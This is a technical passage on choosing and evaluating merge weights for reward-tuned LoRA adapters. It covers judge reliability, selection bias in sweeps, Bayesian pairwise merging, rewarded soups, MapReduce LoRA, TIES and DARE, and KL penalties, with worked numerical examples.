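Published agreement rates for general models are moderate. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) compared models with expert labels on 5,211 pairs of answers to questions, many of them about images. The best two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 72 per cent right. Both are now old, and the task was to judge text rather than generated pictures. MMRB2 is more relevant here because it has 1,000 pairs of generated images. *RubricRM* (2026) uses it to compare newer judges such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

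An accuracy of 72 per cent need not ruin a sweep. If a judge agrees with people with probability a, whichever output they prefer, and people prefer the merged model with probability p, the measured win rate is

0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

A true win rate of 62 per cent would then appear as 55.3 per cent. Differences in win rate between weights shrink to 44 per cent of their true size, so the developer needs about five times as many prompts to detect them, but the peak stays at the same weight. Systematic errors are worse, because more prompts will not remove them.

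Several studies from 2026 describe such errors. In an example from *AlphaGRPO* (2026), the judge model gave two images for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it" the same overall quality score, 0.848, although only one had the tree in front. *AlphaGRPO* proposes asking about the key detail directly ("Does the tree partially hide the bench?"). The title of *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) also supports using comparisons rather than absolute scores.

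The length of a text affects how models judge it. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had four models choose between critiques of photographs written by a person and by a model. Cutting the model's critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 lowered their share of the votes with every judge, by 18.8 points for GPT-4o, 12.4 for GPT-5.5, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shorter critiques may have been less useful, so the drop may not all be bias, but it is another reason to control for length if the adapter makes answers longer.

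The order in which a model judge sees two outputs can also affect its verdict. Shen and colleagues showed every pair to their judges in both orders. In one comparison, the verdict changed with the order on 14 to 29 per cent of pairs of summaries, depending on the preferences the judge was told to apply. Yet when they repeated the whole evaluation, at least 99.6 per cent of the clear verdicts stayed the same, so repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. In another comparison, switching to a judge from a different model family changed a win rate from 55 to 83 per cent.

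Before relying on an automatic judge, the developer can have people label 100 to 200 pairs from the sweep, then calculate how often the judge agrees with them, separately for low and high weights. A judge that agrees with people about 70 per cent of the time at all weights is usable. If agreement falls from 75 per cent at w = 0.25 to 55 per cent at w = 1, the judge is unreliable at the weights where over-optimisation sets in. Reward models and general models can reasonably be used to rule out the poor weights, with people comparing the two or three that remain.

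### A worked choice

The figures in this example are invented. The training reward is scaled so that the base model scores 0 and the trained model scores 1. People compared outputs at each weight with the base model's on 400 prompts. The minimum acceptable diversity is 75 per cent of the base model's.

| w | Training reward | Win rate over base | Diversity, share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
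| 0.25 | 0.30 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 61% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 62% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 58% | 64% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 52% | 48% |

The win rate at w = 0 is 50 per cent without any judging, because both images in each pair would come from the base model with the same seed and be identical. The other win rates have standard errors of about 2.5 percentage points.

A developer who chose the weight by training reward would ship w = 1. People barely prefer that model to the base model, with a win rate of 52 per cent, and it has lost half of its variety. Between w = 0.7 and w = 1, the training reward rises by 0.22 while the win rate falls by 10 points, which is over-optimisation. The floor also rules out weights of 0.85 and 1.

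A weight of 0.7 has the highest win rate, at 62 per cent. A common alternative is the one-standard-error rule, which takes the smallest weight whose score is within one standard error of the best. The standard error here is 2.4 points, so the threshold is 59.6 per cent, and the smallest weight with a win rate above that is 0.5.

The case for 0.7 is that it is the best single estimate of the peak and passes the floor. The one-standard-error rule favours low weights by design, and more strongly when the evaluation is small. With the same win rates from 50 prompts, the threshold would drop to 55.1 per cent and the rule would select 0.25, while with 2,500 prompts it would select 0.7. It is odd for an adapter's strength to depend on the number of evaluation prompts.

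The case for 0.5 is that it gives up one point of win rate, which may not exist, for nine points of diversity. Suppose that the verdict changes between the two weights on 30 per cent of the prompts. The standard error of the difference is then

√( (0.30 − 0.01²) / 400 ) = 0.027

or 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 if the developer had used separate prompts for each weight. To bring it down to half a point would take about 12,000 prompts. The diversity at 0.7 is also uncomfortably near the floor. If that measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the true value could well be below 75. Finally, the known biases of judges mostly favour strong, saturated images, so the true peak is more likely to be below the measured one than above it.

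Based on these figures, 0.5 seems the better choice, unless the product shows one image per prompt and variety matters little. *Change Partners at Every Layer* also breaks ties in favor of the smaller scale, and *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) treats small score differences as ties because each merge used only one seed.

### Why the winning score is too high

The 62 per cent at w = 0.7 is probably an overestimate, even if every judge was fair. Each measured score is the true score plus noise, and the highest score tends to belong to a weight that had good luck. Suppose that k weights are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. With a standard error of 2.4 points, the best score exceeds the truth on average by:

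| Number of weights | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 4.5 points |

Evaluating every weight on the same prompts makes their errors similar, which reduces the overstatement. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for five weights falls to 2.0 points. It also shrinks if one weight is truly much better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which weight is chosen.

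The final test removes this bias because the fresh prompts had no influence on which weight won. If the chosen weight scores 59 per cent there, that is the figure to report, and nothing has gone wrong. The developer should decide beforehand what to do if the weight fails a floor on the fresh prompts, such as moving to the next lower weight on the grid. Trying all the weights on the final-test prompts and picking the best would turn those prompts into a second selection set.

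Yu and Choi's experiments show this risk. They averaged the last 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 checkpoints of a training run, shortlisted the best averages, tried weighted versions of those, and reported results on the same benchmarks they had used for shortlisting. The best version beat the final checkpoint by 0.4 points on the combined score and by 0.15 points on GSM8K. The change of hardware alone had moved a GSM8K score by 1.6 points. The improvement may be real, but confirming it would require a test on new problems.

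A selection set becomes less reliable with reuse for the same reason. A developer who uses the same 400 prompts to compare five weights, then four training checkpoints, then three guidance strengths is choosing among up to 60 combinations. If all 60 were equally good, the top scorer would appear about 5.6 points better than it is. This can happen even if the developer never trains on the prompts, because each decision fits the model a little more closely to their peculiarities. It helps to count the decisions and to replace the prompts occasionally.

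### When to choose again

The result applies to one adapter on one base model, with one sampler and one kind of prompt. A new base model changes both the parameters the adapter is added to and how much there is to improve. *CORAM* (2026) tests a formula for the merge coefficient with a constant that depends on the base model. For each of four bases, the constant could be estimated from the other three. A fifth had a far higher value of the dispersion measure behind the formula, about 16 compared with 1.3 to 3.5, and got its own constant, which could not be tested on a second base of that kind because there was none. A weight that worked on several base models is thus a good starting point for a new one, but it still needs to be tested there.

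Guidance calls for special care. At each step, the sampler computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then combines them:

prediction = without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt)

Raising the guidance scale g usually gives stronger colours and contrast, as some reward-tuned adapters do. The two effects can add up, so a good weight at g = 4 may be too high at g = 8. Preference models also favour strong guidance, so an adapter may score higher just by having the same effect. For this reason, *Guidance Matters* compares other guidance methods with ordinary guidance of equal effective strength. The developer can likewise add the base model at one or two higher guidance scales to the sweep. If the base model then scores as well as the tuned model, the adapter has added little.

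The best weight may change with a different sampler or far fewer steps, because both alter how small differences in each prediction accumulate. It may also change with a new group of users. Someone who chose the weight on fantasy portraits has learned little about product photographs or diagrams, where extra detail can be a fault. A full sweep is often unnecessary in these cases. Testing the old weight and one neighbour on each side, on fresh prompts from the new setting, will usually show whether the best weight has changed.

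### Searching with fewer evaluations

The easiest way to reduce the number of human comparisons is to calculate the floors first. In the worked example, automatic diversity scores would have excluded the weights 0.85 and 1 before anyone compared a pair, avoiding 800 of the 2,000 human comparisons.

The developer can also reduce the number of comparisons by testing in rounds. Testing five weights on 100 prompts each, dropping the two worst, and testing the other three on 300 more prompts each takes 1,400 comparisons instead of 2,000. Standard errors in the first round are 5 points, so it is safer to drop only weights that are clearly behind.

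Interval searches test even fewer weights. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) uses a binary search between 0 and 2 on validation data. Golden-section search, a standard method for a curve with one peak, compares two weights inside the interval, discards the part beyond the worse one and reuses the better one. Each further test cuts the interval to 62 per cent of its length, so six tests narrow a range of 1.5 to less than 0.15, where a grid in steps of 0.1 would need 16. But each cut relies on one comparison, and if noise reverses it, the search discards the part with the peak and cannot recover it. Interval searches are therefore suitable for precise automatic scores but risky for a few hundred votes.

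A sweep can also stop early. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) raises the coefficient from 0.1 in steps of 0.1 and stops after ten steps without improvement, but always tests 1.0. Ten steps add 1.0 to the weight, so if the peak were at 0.5, the sweep would continue to 1.5. This rule is cautious, but expensive if people are the judges.

Fitting a curve gets more out of the same votes. For the worked example, the least-squares parabola through the base model's 50 per cent is

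win rate = 50 + 41.8w − 38.7w²

The fitted parabola differs from the measured values by at most about 2 points, less than their standard error, and peaks at w = 0.54 with a win rate of 61.3 per cent. Because the fit uses all five measurements, one lucky score has less influence than it would if the developer chose the weight with the highest score. The fit also gives some independent support for a weight near 0.5. However, the parabola is an assumption, and if the true curve is lopsided, the fit would put the peak in the wrong place.

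### Bayesian pairwise merging

Shen and colleagues infer merge coefficients from a person's choices between outputs. Their method, Bayesian pairwise merging, starts with a library of LoRA adapters for one base model, each trained on a different reward such as brevity, readability or factual overlap. It aims to find the mixture that suits one user without asking the user for numbers or doing new training.

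The user sees two outputs for the same input and picks one. The reward models score both outputs on every reward, and the method standardises each reward, takes the differences, and divides them by the largest one in absolute size. With d for the resulting list of differences and v for the unknown importance of each reward to this user (the entries of v are never negative and add up to one), the chance of choosing the first output is

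P(first output) = σ( v·d / τ )

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a temperature τ that is low for decisive users and high for erratic ones. If the two rewards are brevity and completeness, an output that is better on brevity and somewhat worse on completeness might have d = (1, −0.4). For a user with v = (0.7, 0.3) and τ = 0.5, v·d = 0.58, so the user picks that output 76 per cent of the time.

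The method averages over many values of v instead of picking the single best fit, because many values can explain a handful of choices. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over v and τ that on average gives every reward the same importance. Each choice makes some values of v more probable and others less. The merge coefficients are the average of v under the updated distribution. Without any choices, all the adapters are mixed equally.

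Shen and colleagues tested it on summaries of radiology reports with 29 adapters, image captions with 21 and short stories with 16. In nearly all the experiments, a language model stood in for the user and was told to judge as one of six or seven personas per task, such as an emergency doctor or a children's librarian. The pairs of outputs came from the single adapters, the equal mixture and 20 random mixtures, on 250 inputs that were not in the test set. The researchers kept only the choices that stayed the same when the order of the pair was reversed, and gave the method between 10 and 500 of them.

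The table shows how often the personas preferred the outputs of Bayesian pairwise merging after 100 choices, leaving out ties and order-dependent verdicts.

| Compared with | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Base model | 76.8% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Best fit without a prior | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| DPO training for each persona | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

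The fit with the prior beat the equal mixture in all three tasks with as few as 10 choices, but the personas preferred the simpler best fit, which uses the same choice model without the prior. With up to 100 choices, the prior made the coefficients vary less from one sample of choices to another. Training a separate model by DPO also gave better outputs with this many choices, but cost more per user.

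Leaving out undecided pairs makes the win rate look higher. On summaries with 500 choices, the win rate over the equal mixture was 88.4 per cent without those pairs, but about 35 per cent of verdicts had changed when the order of the pair was reversed. Counting each of these reversals and each tie as half a win gives 74.0 per cent.

The method also reports how uncertain the coefficients are. In simulations that matched its assumptions, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 88.9 per cent of cases after 10 choices and 89.2 per cent after 25. Intervals from the prior alone had equally good coverage and were slightly narrower on average, so the user's choices contributed little to the coverage at these budgets. When Shen and colleagues deliberately made the prior too narrow, coverage of v fell to between 71 and 77 per cent.

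Human evidence is limited. One of the researchers chose between captions under two instructions, making 100 usable choices for a picture book and 89 for a photography magazine. On new images, this annotator preferred the picture-book model 44 times and the equal mixture 8 times, with 48 ties. The same annotator preferred the magazine model to the mixture 84 times and the mixture 7 times. The captions weren't labeled with model names, but the annotator knew the hypothesis.

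A user who gives brevity an importance of 0.3 is also not necessarily best served by a brevity adapter at a weight of 0.3. Shen and colleagues tested this on captions by using the inferred v to score other candidates, and in 125 of 126 cases a single adapter scored higher than the recommended mixture. Users might not prefer the single adapter, though, since on summaries the personas liked the mixtures far better than the highest-scoring candidates.

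For one reward-tuned adapter, the method cannot set the merge weight at all. Its coefficients add up to one and the base model is not among the things it mixes, so with a single adapter the answer is always 1. It sets the proportions between adapters and leaves their total strength alone. A developer could borrow the idea by showing people pairs of outputs from different merge weights and fitting

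P(prefers w1 to w2) = σ( u(w1) − u(w2) ), with u(w) = aw − bw²

A prior on a and b would then give a distribution for the peak, a/(2b), and show when more votes are worth collecting. Shen and colleagues did not test this version, and it would need the same floors and final test as any other search.

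## Setting weights for several reward adapters

A developer may have one adapter trained for attractive images, another for legible lettering and a third for following the prompt, and want all three improvements in one model. The merged weights are then

W = W0 + w1 Δ1 + w2 Δ2 + w3 Δ3

where each Δ is an adapter's full update, (alpha/r) BA, with that adapter's own alpha and rank. The weights settle two things at once: the ratio between the adapters and the total distance from the base model. Bayesian pairwise merging sets only the ratio, and most other published methods also vary the ratio while holding the sum of the weights at 1.

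### Ratio and total distance

Suppose two updates both have length 1, measured by the Frobenius norm. The length of their weighted sum is

length = √( w1² + w2² + 2 w1 w2 c )

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for updates at right angles, which have nothing in common, and 1 for updates in the same direction.

| Cosine | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
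|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weights that add up to 1 don't keep the model at a constant distance from the base. As the weight shifts from one adapter to the other, the model moves closer to the base and then away again. If both adapters are over-optimised, an equal mixture may look better than either of them simply because it is weaker. The effect grows with the number of adapters. The average of n updates at right angles has length 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three adapters and 0.19 for 29.

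Giving two adapters a weight of 1 each risks overapplying any effect they share. Although neither weight looks excessive, if both adapters make colours more saturated, the merged model gets roughly twice that change.

### Adding updates, not factors

The sum must use the full updates. Adding the thin matrices first and multiplying afterwards gives

(B1 + B2)(A1 + A2) = B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1

The last two terms are cross terms, which combine one adapter's B with the other's A. Neither training run produced or scored them.

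In a small example, B1 is the column (1, 0), A1 is the row (1, 0), B2 is the column (0, 1) and A2 is the row (0, 1). The correct sum of the updates has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the factors before multiplying them gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the cross terms are as large as the real update. Applying the weights to the factors also adds the squared-weight error.

The result of averaging the factors B and A also depends on the signs they happened to get in training. Flipping the signs of both factors leaves an adapter's update unchanged, because the two signs cancel. But averaging the original factors with the flipped ones gives zero instead of that update.

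To keep the combined adapter separate from the base model, a developer can place the B matrices side by side, each multiplied by its weight and its alpha/r, and stack the A matrices. The product of the two resulting matrices is the correct sum. Two adapters of rank 128 become one of rank 256. Papers are often vague about this. Clark and colleagues write their mixtures as sums of "LoRA parameters", and the pseudocode of Chen and colleagues averages "adapters", so someone who copies either formula literally could end up with cross terms.

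### Rewarded soups

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced the mixing of models trained on different rewards. They train a copy of the same starting model on each reward, then average the copies' weights using non-negative coefficients λ that sum to 1. To choose λ, they sample many sets of coefficients and keep the one that scores best on validation examples. The usual alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, mixes the rewards instead of the weights and needs a new training run for each ratio of rewards.

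The shared starting model matters because a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Two networks trained from scratch can compute similar functions with their units arranged differently, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated units. Copies of one pretrained model keep the same arrangement and stay close together during fine-tuning. Adapters for different base models, or for different versions of one, don't share a starting model.

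The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. The second is that the averaged models form a Pareto front, so no model from the same kind of training scores higher than any of them on one reward without scoring lower on another. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic and their curvatures share the same main directions.

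A simple case shows what this implies for the coefficients. Suppose that each adapter has reached the maximum of its own reward, and that reward i falls by h_i times the squared distance from there. For a user who gives the rewards the importances μ, the best model is the average with

λ_i = μ_i h_i / (sum of μ_j h_j over all rewards)

When the rewards have equal curvatures h, the coefficients equal the importances. When the importances are equal but the curvatures are 3 and 1, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25, because the first reward falls more at the same distance from its peak.

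The coefficients add up to 1 here only because each reward falls when the model moves in *any* direction away from that reward's peak. If a lettering adapter and an aesthetic adapter don't affect each other's rewards, weights of 1 and 1 are best. Weights of 0.5 each would keep only 75 per cent of each gain.

In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7b with LoRA and PPO. For news summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two separately tuned models, consistent with the first hypothesis, and came close to the front from multi-objective training. The area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for multi-objective training on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. The two methods therefore performed about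 equally well, but averaging needed two training runs instead of one per ratio. In image captioning, an equal average of five models gave the best compromise between five text-overlap scores.

All these fronts plot the training rewards. If both adapters have learned to exploit their reward models, every merged model on the front may exploit them too.

### A grid over two image rewards

Clark and colleagues trained one adapter on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then merged them at every combination of the weights 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used the same starting noise throughout, so any differences among the 16 images come from the weights.

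This grid varies the total weight as well as the ratio. From 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 1, the total grows while the weights stay equal. Moving from 1 and 0 through 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1 changes the ratio but keeps the total at 1. The mixed images combine the two styles and have more saturation and detail than the base model's, and the transitions between them are smooth. The grid has no scores, so it can't show whether weights of 1 and 1 are too high. That seems likely, because both reward models are built on CLIP and probably change the images in similar ways.

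Clark and colleagues also trained one adapter on a weighted sum of rewards, with weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for an aesthetic score. The weights differ so much because the rewards' gradients have very different sizes. They picked the weights by looking at samples from a few settings, each of which required its own training run.

### MapReduce LoRA

Averaging once tends to leave the merged model well behind each separately trained adapter on that adapter's own reward. In MapReduce LoRA, Chen and colleagues therefore alternate training and merging:

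1. Train a fresh adapter for each reward, starting from the current base model.
2. Average the adapters, by default with equal weights.
3. Fold the average into the base model.
4. Start again from the merged model, with new adapters.

The table gives the scores for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GenEval checks objects and their positions, and OCR measures how legible the lettering is. Joint training trains one adapter on all three sets of prompts, each with its own reward.

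| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval adapter | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| PickScore adapter | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
| OCR adapter | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| One-shot soup, a third each | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |
| MapReduce LoRA, four rounds | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |

The soup keeps 44 per cent of the GenEval adapter's gain, 31 per cent of the PickScore adapter's and 61 per cent of the OCR adapter's. MapReduce LoRA keeps 88, 49 and 97 per cent of those gains. Joint training does slightly better on GenEval and OCR but gains little on PickScore.

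Under Rame and colleagues' first hypothesis, the soup should score at least as high as the average of the three adapters, which is 0.79 on GenEval, 22.34 on PickScore and 0.77 on OCR. The soup matches the average on GenEval, exceeds it on OCR and falls slightly short on PickScore. The hypothesis is nearly right, but it is a weak claim, because a model merged from three adapters can satisfy it and still lose most of each specialist's gain.

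The soup may have done worse partly because its total weight was too low. In the 13 three-way mixtures that Chen and colleagues list for each round, the weights always add up to 1. PickScore gained about a third of its full improvement at a third of the weight, which suggests that the gain is nearly proportional to the weight and that larger weights could raise it further. Giving each adapter a weight of 0.6 might have closed some of the gap without more training.

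The comparison also favours MapReduce LoRA because it trained for longer. The soup's score equals that of the first merge, after 10,200 training steps across the three adapters, while MapReduce LoRA's four rounds took 20,200. On the video generator HunyuanVideo, MapReduce LoRA beat the separate adapters on their own rewards, with 4.81 against 4.37 for visual quality and 1.81 against 1.66 for motion. But its visual-quality adapters trained for 440 steps over three rounds, while the separate adapter's score comes from the first round alone, which took 200.

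A fairer test held the total number of training steps constant. Going from one merge to ten raised GenEval by 11.8 per cent, OCR by 10.7 per cent and PickScore by 1.6 per cent. Four merges gave nearly all of this improvement. Ten merges scored only 1.1 per cent higher than four on GenEval and no higher on OCR. Repeated merging therefore helps even without extra training, although this test did not vary the soup's total weight either.

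Scores that no adapter was trained on give some evidence about over-optimisation. On another generator, FLUX.1-dev, Chen and colleagues trained the PickScore adapter without a KL penalty. The score on VILA, a model of aesthetic quality, fell from the base model's 6.63 to 5.51, while the score on the preference model MPS rose from 12.37 to 12.76. The one-shot soup, which used only a third of this adapter, scored 6.65 on VILA and 12.73 on MPS, so diluting the over-optimised adapter apparently removed the damage and kept almost all of the MPS gain. MapReduce LoRA scored 12.95 on MPS, and its VILA score of 6.57 was just below the base model's.

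Repeated merging makes the weights harder to adjust later, because each round folds an equal mixture of adapters into the base model and only the latest adapters can still be reweighted. Changing the ratio moved the OCR score between 0.66 and 0.93 after the first round, but only between 0.85 and 0.95 after the third. The method also resets the reference model for the KL penalty after every merge, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not its total distance from the original. A developer can still control that distance by saving the original weights and scaling the whole difference between them and the final weights, as with a fully fine-tuned model.

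### Does repeated merging have to converge?

Chen and colleagues offer a proof that each round brings the model closer to the highest possible average reward. They treat one round of training as a step from the current model θk to

θ_i = the θ that maximises f_i(θ) − ‖θ − θk‖² / (2η)

where f_i is the reward and η controls how far a round may go. Averaging the θ_i gives the next model. Under their assumptions, each round multiplies the remaining gap by at most some fixed factor below 1. If that factor were 0.7, one merge would leave up to 70 per cent of the gap and four merges up to 24 per cent.

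The proof needs the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a steep slope wherever the average reward F is far below its maximum F*:

½ ‖∇F‖² ≥ μ (F* − F)

Here μ is a positive constant. The condition rules out lower peaks where training could get stuck. Chen and colleagues justify it by saying that the generator's output changes smoothly with its parameters, but a smooth surface can have many peaks. They accept in their supplement that the reward surfaces can be highly non-convex.

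They also assume that a round never moves two starting points further apart, which holds where the reward surface curves downwards. But where it curves upwards with curvature h, a round multiplies the distance between them by 1/(1 − ηh), which doubles it at ηh = 0.5. Their limit on η doesn't prevent this.

Even with well-behaved rewards, repeated merging can settle away from the peak of the average reward. Suppose there is one parameter, and one reward peaks at 0 with curvature 9 while another peaks at 1 with curvature 1. Their average peaks at 0.1. If each adapter trains to its own peak in every round, repeated merging stays at 0.5. With the largest η that the proof allows, it settles at 0.17, and only very short rounds bring it close to 0.1. This example supports merging often, as does the test at constant training steps, but it contradicts the claim that the process stops exactly where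 the average reward peaks.

A sound proof would still concern only the average *training* reward, not true quality.

### Interference between updates

Two adapters interfere when one undoes or distorts what the other learned. TIES, a common remedy, drops the smallest changes, picks a sign for each parameter and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three adapters change a parameter by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.3, and none of these changes is small enough to drop. The plain average is 0.07. TIES picks the positive sign, because the positive changes total 0.5 and the negative change is only 0.3, and averages the two positive changes to 0.25. DARE randomly drops some of each adapter's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. It is often applied before a TIES merge.

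In this example, TIES removed a conflict but also made the change almost four times as large. Comparing it with plain averaging at the same coefficients therefore mixes the effect of resolving conflicts with the effect of a larger total change.

*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) addresses two problems specific to LoRA. An adapter of rank 16 contains 16 directions, and merging its update as one block loses some of them. The directions also differ in how strongly they affect the outcome. Its method, TARA, optimises the coefficients of the individual directions by gradient descent.

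"Preference" here means how much importance a user gives each task, not a human preference reward. The adapters were trained to classify images, compare sentences or answer questions about images. On six image tasks, the better of TARA's two variants kept an average of 76.0 per cent of the separate adapters' accuracy, compared with 73.8 per cent for TIES and 66.6 per cent for a scaled plain sum. Reward adapters are often trained on similar prompts and may conflict less, but this work did not include them.

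### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Reward-tuned adapters may be easier to merge than adapters trained on fixed examples. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with supervised training and once with GRPO. They then merged the models in pairs and measured the average loss of performance.

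| Merging method | Loss, supervised | Loss, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 22% | 17% |
| Scaled sum | 18% | 8.3% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 7.1% |

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing a plain average with a scaled sum halved the loss, and TIES gained only about one more point. The average and the scaled sum combine the same updates, so the improvement presumably comes from the total weight. Sweeping the total weight is therefore a better first step than trying a more elaborate merging method.

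One explanation is that updates from reinforcement learning are smaller, so they overwrite less of what the other model learned. On mathematics, the update from supervised training had a length of 6.5, while the one from reinforcement learning had a length of 0.78. Combining a reward-tuned adapter with a supervised one at equal weights could therefore make the supervised change about eight times as large as the reward-tuned one.

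Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning slows down by itself, because once all the answers to a question earn the same reward, none is better than average and the updates shrink. They say this holds for GRPO too, which divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. This is correct for a right-or-wrong reward, where the average size of the result is 2√(p(1 − p)) for a share p of right answers. It falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0.2 at p = 0.99. But a preference score is continuous, and if the scores in a group follow a normal distribution, the average size stays near 0.8 however close together they are. Training on PickScore with GRPO may therefore not slow down in this way, and the favourable merging result may not fully carry over to the adapters it produces. The result is even weaker evidence about adapters trained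 with the reward model's gradient.

### How long to train before merging

The checkpoint that performs best on its own is not necessarily the best one to merge. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained supervised adapters for five kinds of task on language models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They saved checkpoints at between 0.25 and 5 times the training length that gave the lowest loss on held-out examples.

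Plain averaging worked best with undertrained adapters, those trained for 0.25 to 0.75 times the best training length. It had lost 14 to 23 percentage points by five times the best length. TIES worked best with overtrained adapters, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did at the best length. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that long training adds many small or contradictory changes, which plain averaging keeps and TIES removes.

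The evidence that overtraining helps merging is weak. Horoi and colleagues found in 2025 that longer training made TIES and DARE worse for other kinds of model. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their higher LoRA rank, but they tested only one model family and used a constant learning rate, which may exaggerate the effect. Overtraining is riskier for reward-tuned adapters because the changes from late training may be large and consistent rather than small and contradictory. If two adapters have both learned to oversaturate images, their changes agree in sign and TIES will keep them.

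The evidence for merging early is stronger, since both studies of training length support it for plain averaging and MapReduce LoRA did better with shorter rounds. A developer with saved checkpoints should include an earlier one from each adapter in the comparison.

### Searching over several weights

A full grid soon becomes too large. With six values per adapter, three adapters give 216 models. It is cheaper to fix a ratio and sweep the total:

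1. Sweep each adapter alone and note its best weight.
2. Multiply all these weights by a common factor t, and test values of t such as 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.2.
3. At the best t, try a few neighbouring ratios.

If two adapters do best alone at 0.6 and 0.8, then t = 0.5 means weights of 0.3 and 0.4. When the adapters improve unrelated qualities, the best t should be near 1. When they make the same change, it should be near 0.5, since together they would otherwise apply it twice. The cosine between the updates gives an early hint. Its numerator is cheap to compute for each matrix as

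(alpha1/r1)(alpha2/r2) × trace of (B1ᵀB2)(A2A1ᵀ)

summed over all the matrices that both adapters change. Dividing by the lengths of the two full updates gives the cosine.

Tracing a Pareto front makes more sense when users want different compromises, or when nobody can say in advance how much attractiveness to give up for better lettering. Chen and colleagues use 11 ratios for two adapters, from 1:0 to 0:1 in steps of 0.1. The axes should show held-out measures instead of the training rewards. The developer then removes every model that another equals or beats on all measures, and chooses among the rest.

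Noise in the scores can determine which models are kept. After the third merge on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Chen and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.91 and a PickScore of 22.77 at equal weights, against 0.90 and 22.64 with more weight on the GenEval adapter. The equal mixture scores higher on both, but GenEval has 553 test cases, so a score near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.013, and the order on GenEval could easily be reversed.

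A front whose weights add up to 1 also has the dip in distance described above. To compare ratios at equal strength, the developer can divide each pair of weights by the length of the combined update. For two updates of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, an equal mixture has weights of 0.58 and 0.58, and a three-to-one mixture has 0.83 and 0.28. Repeating the front at two or three lengths shows whether a better compromise lies nearer the base model or further from it. Eleven ratios at three lengths make 33 candidates, so the final test on fresh prompts matters even more than with a single adapter.

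## Alternatives to a single fixed weight

A single merge weight scales everything the adapter learned by the same factor at every sampling step. A developer can instead limit over-optimisation during training, vary the weight during sampling, mix the predictions of two models, or train again from a partly merged model. Some of these options keep more variety or more of the improvement than scaling does, but most need extra training runs or make the model slower.

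### KL penalties and earlier checkpoints

A KL penalty changes what the adapter learns, because training favors a change in the outputs only if it increases the reward by more than it increases the penalty. Scaling shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the finished update alike, while a penalty can lead to a different update. Early stopping keeps the same objective but uses a checkpoint saved before the damage appeared. Weight decay is a milder control that pulls B and A towards zero, which pulls the model towards the base. Clark and colleagues found that it helped slightly.

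The main drawback of a KL penalty is having to search for its strength, λ. Each run by Jena and colleagues took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 50, or 256 GPU-hours for one base model and one reward. Judging by the images, the best value for SDXL was 10. For the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 it was 0.1, and that model broke down at values that suited SDXL. A λ taken from another model can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Scaling needs one training run, and early stopping needs only the checkpoints saved during training.

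In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Clark and colleagues found that scaling the adapter works better than a KL penalty or early stopping. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as a rough check for over-optimisation, so a good method should raise HPSv2 without lowering PickScore. They tested one adapter at several merge weights, several checkpoints from a run, and several models trained with different KL penalties.

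Both reward models in this comparison started from the same version of CLIP, so PickScore may miss some of the errors that HPSv2 rewards. The KL penalty used only the noise predictions from the last sampling step, so it did little to directly limit changes to the early steps. A penalty on every step might have worked better.

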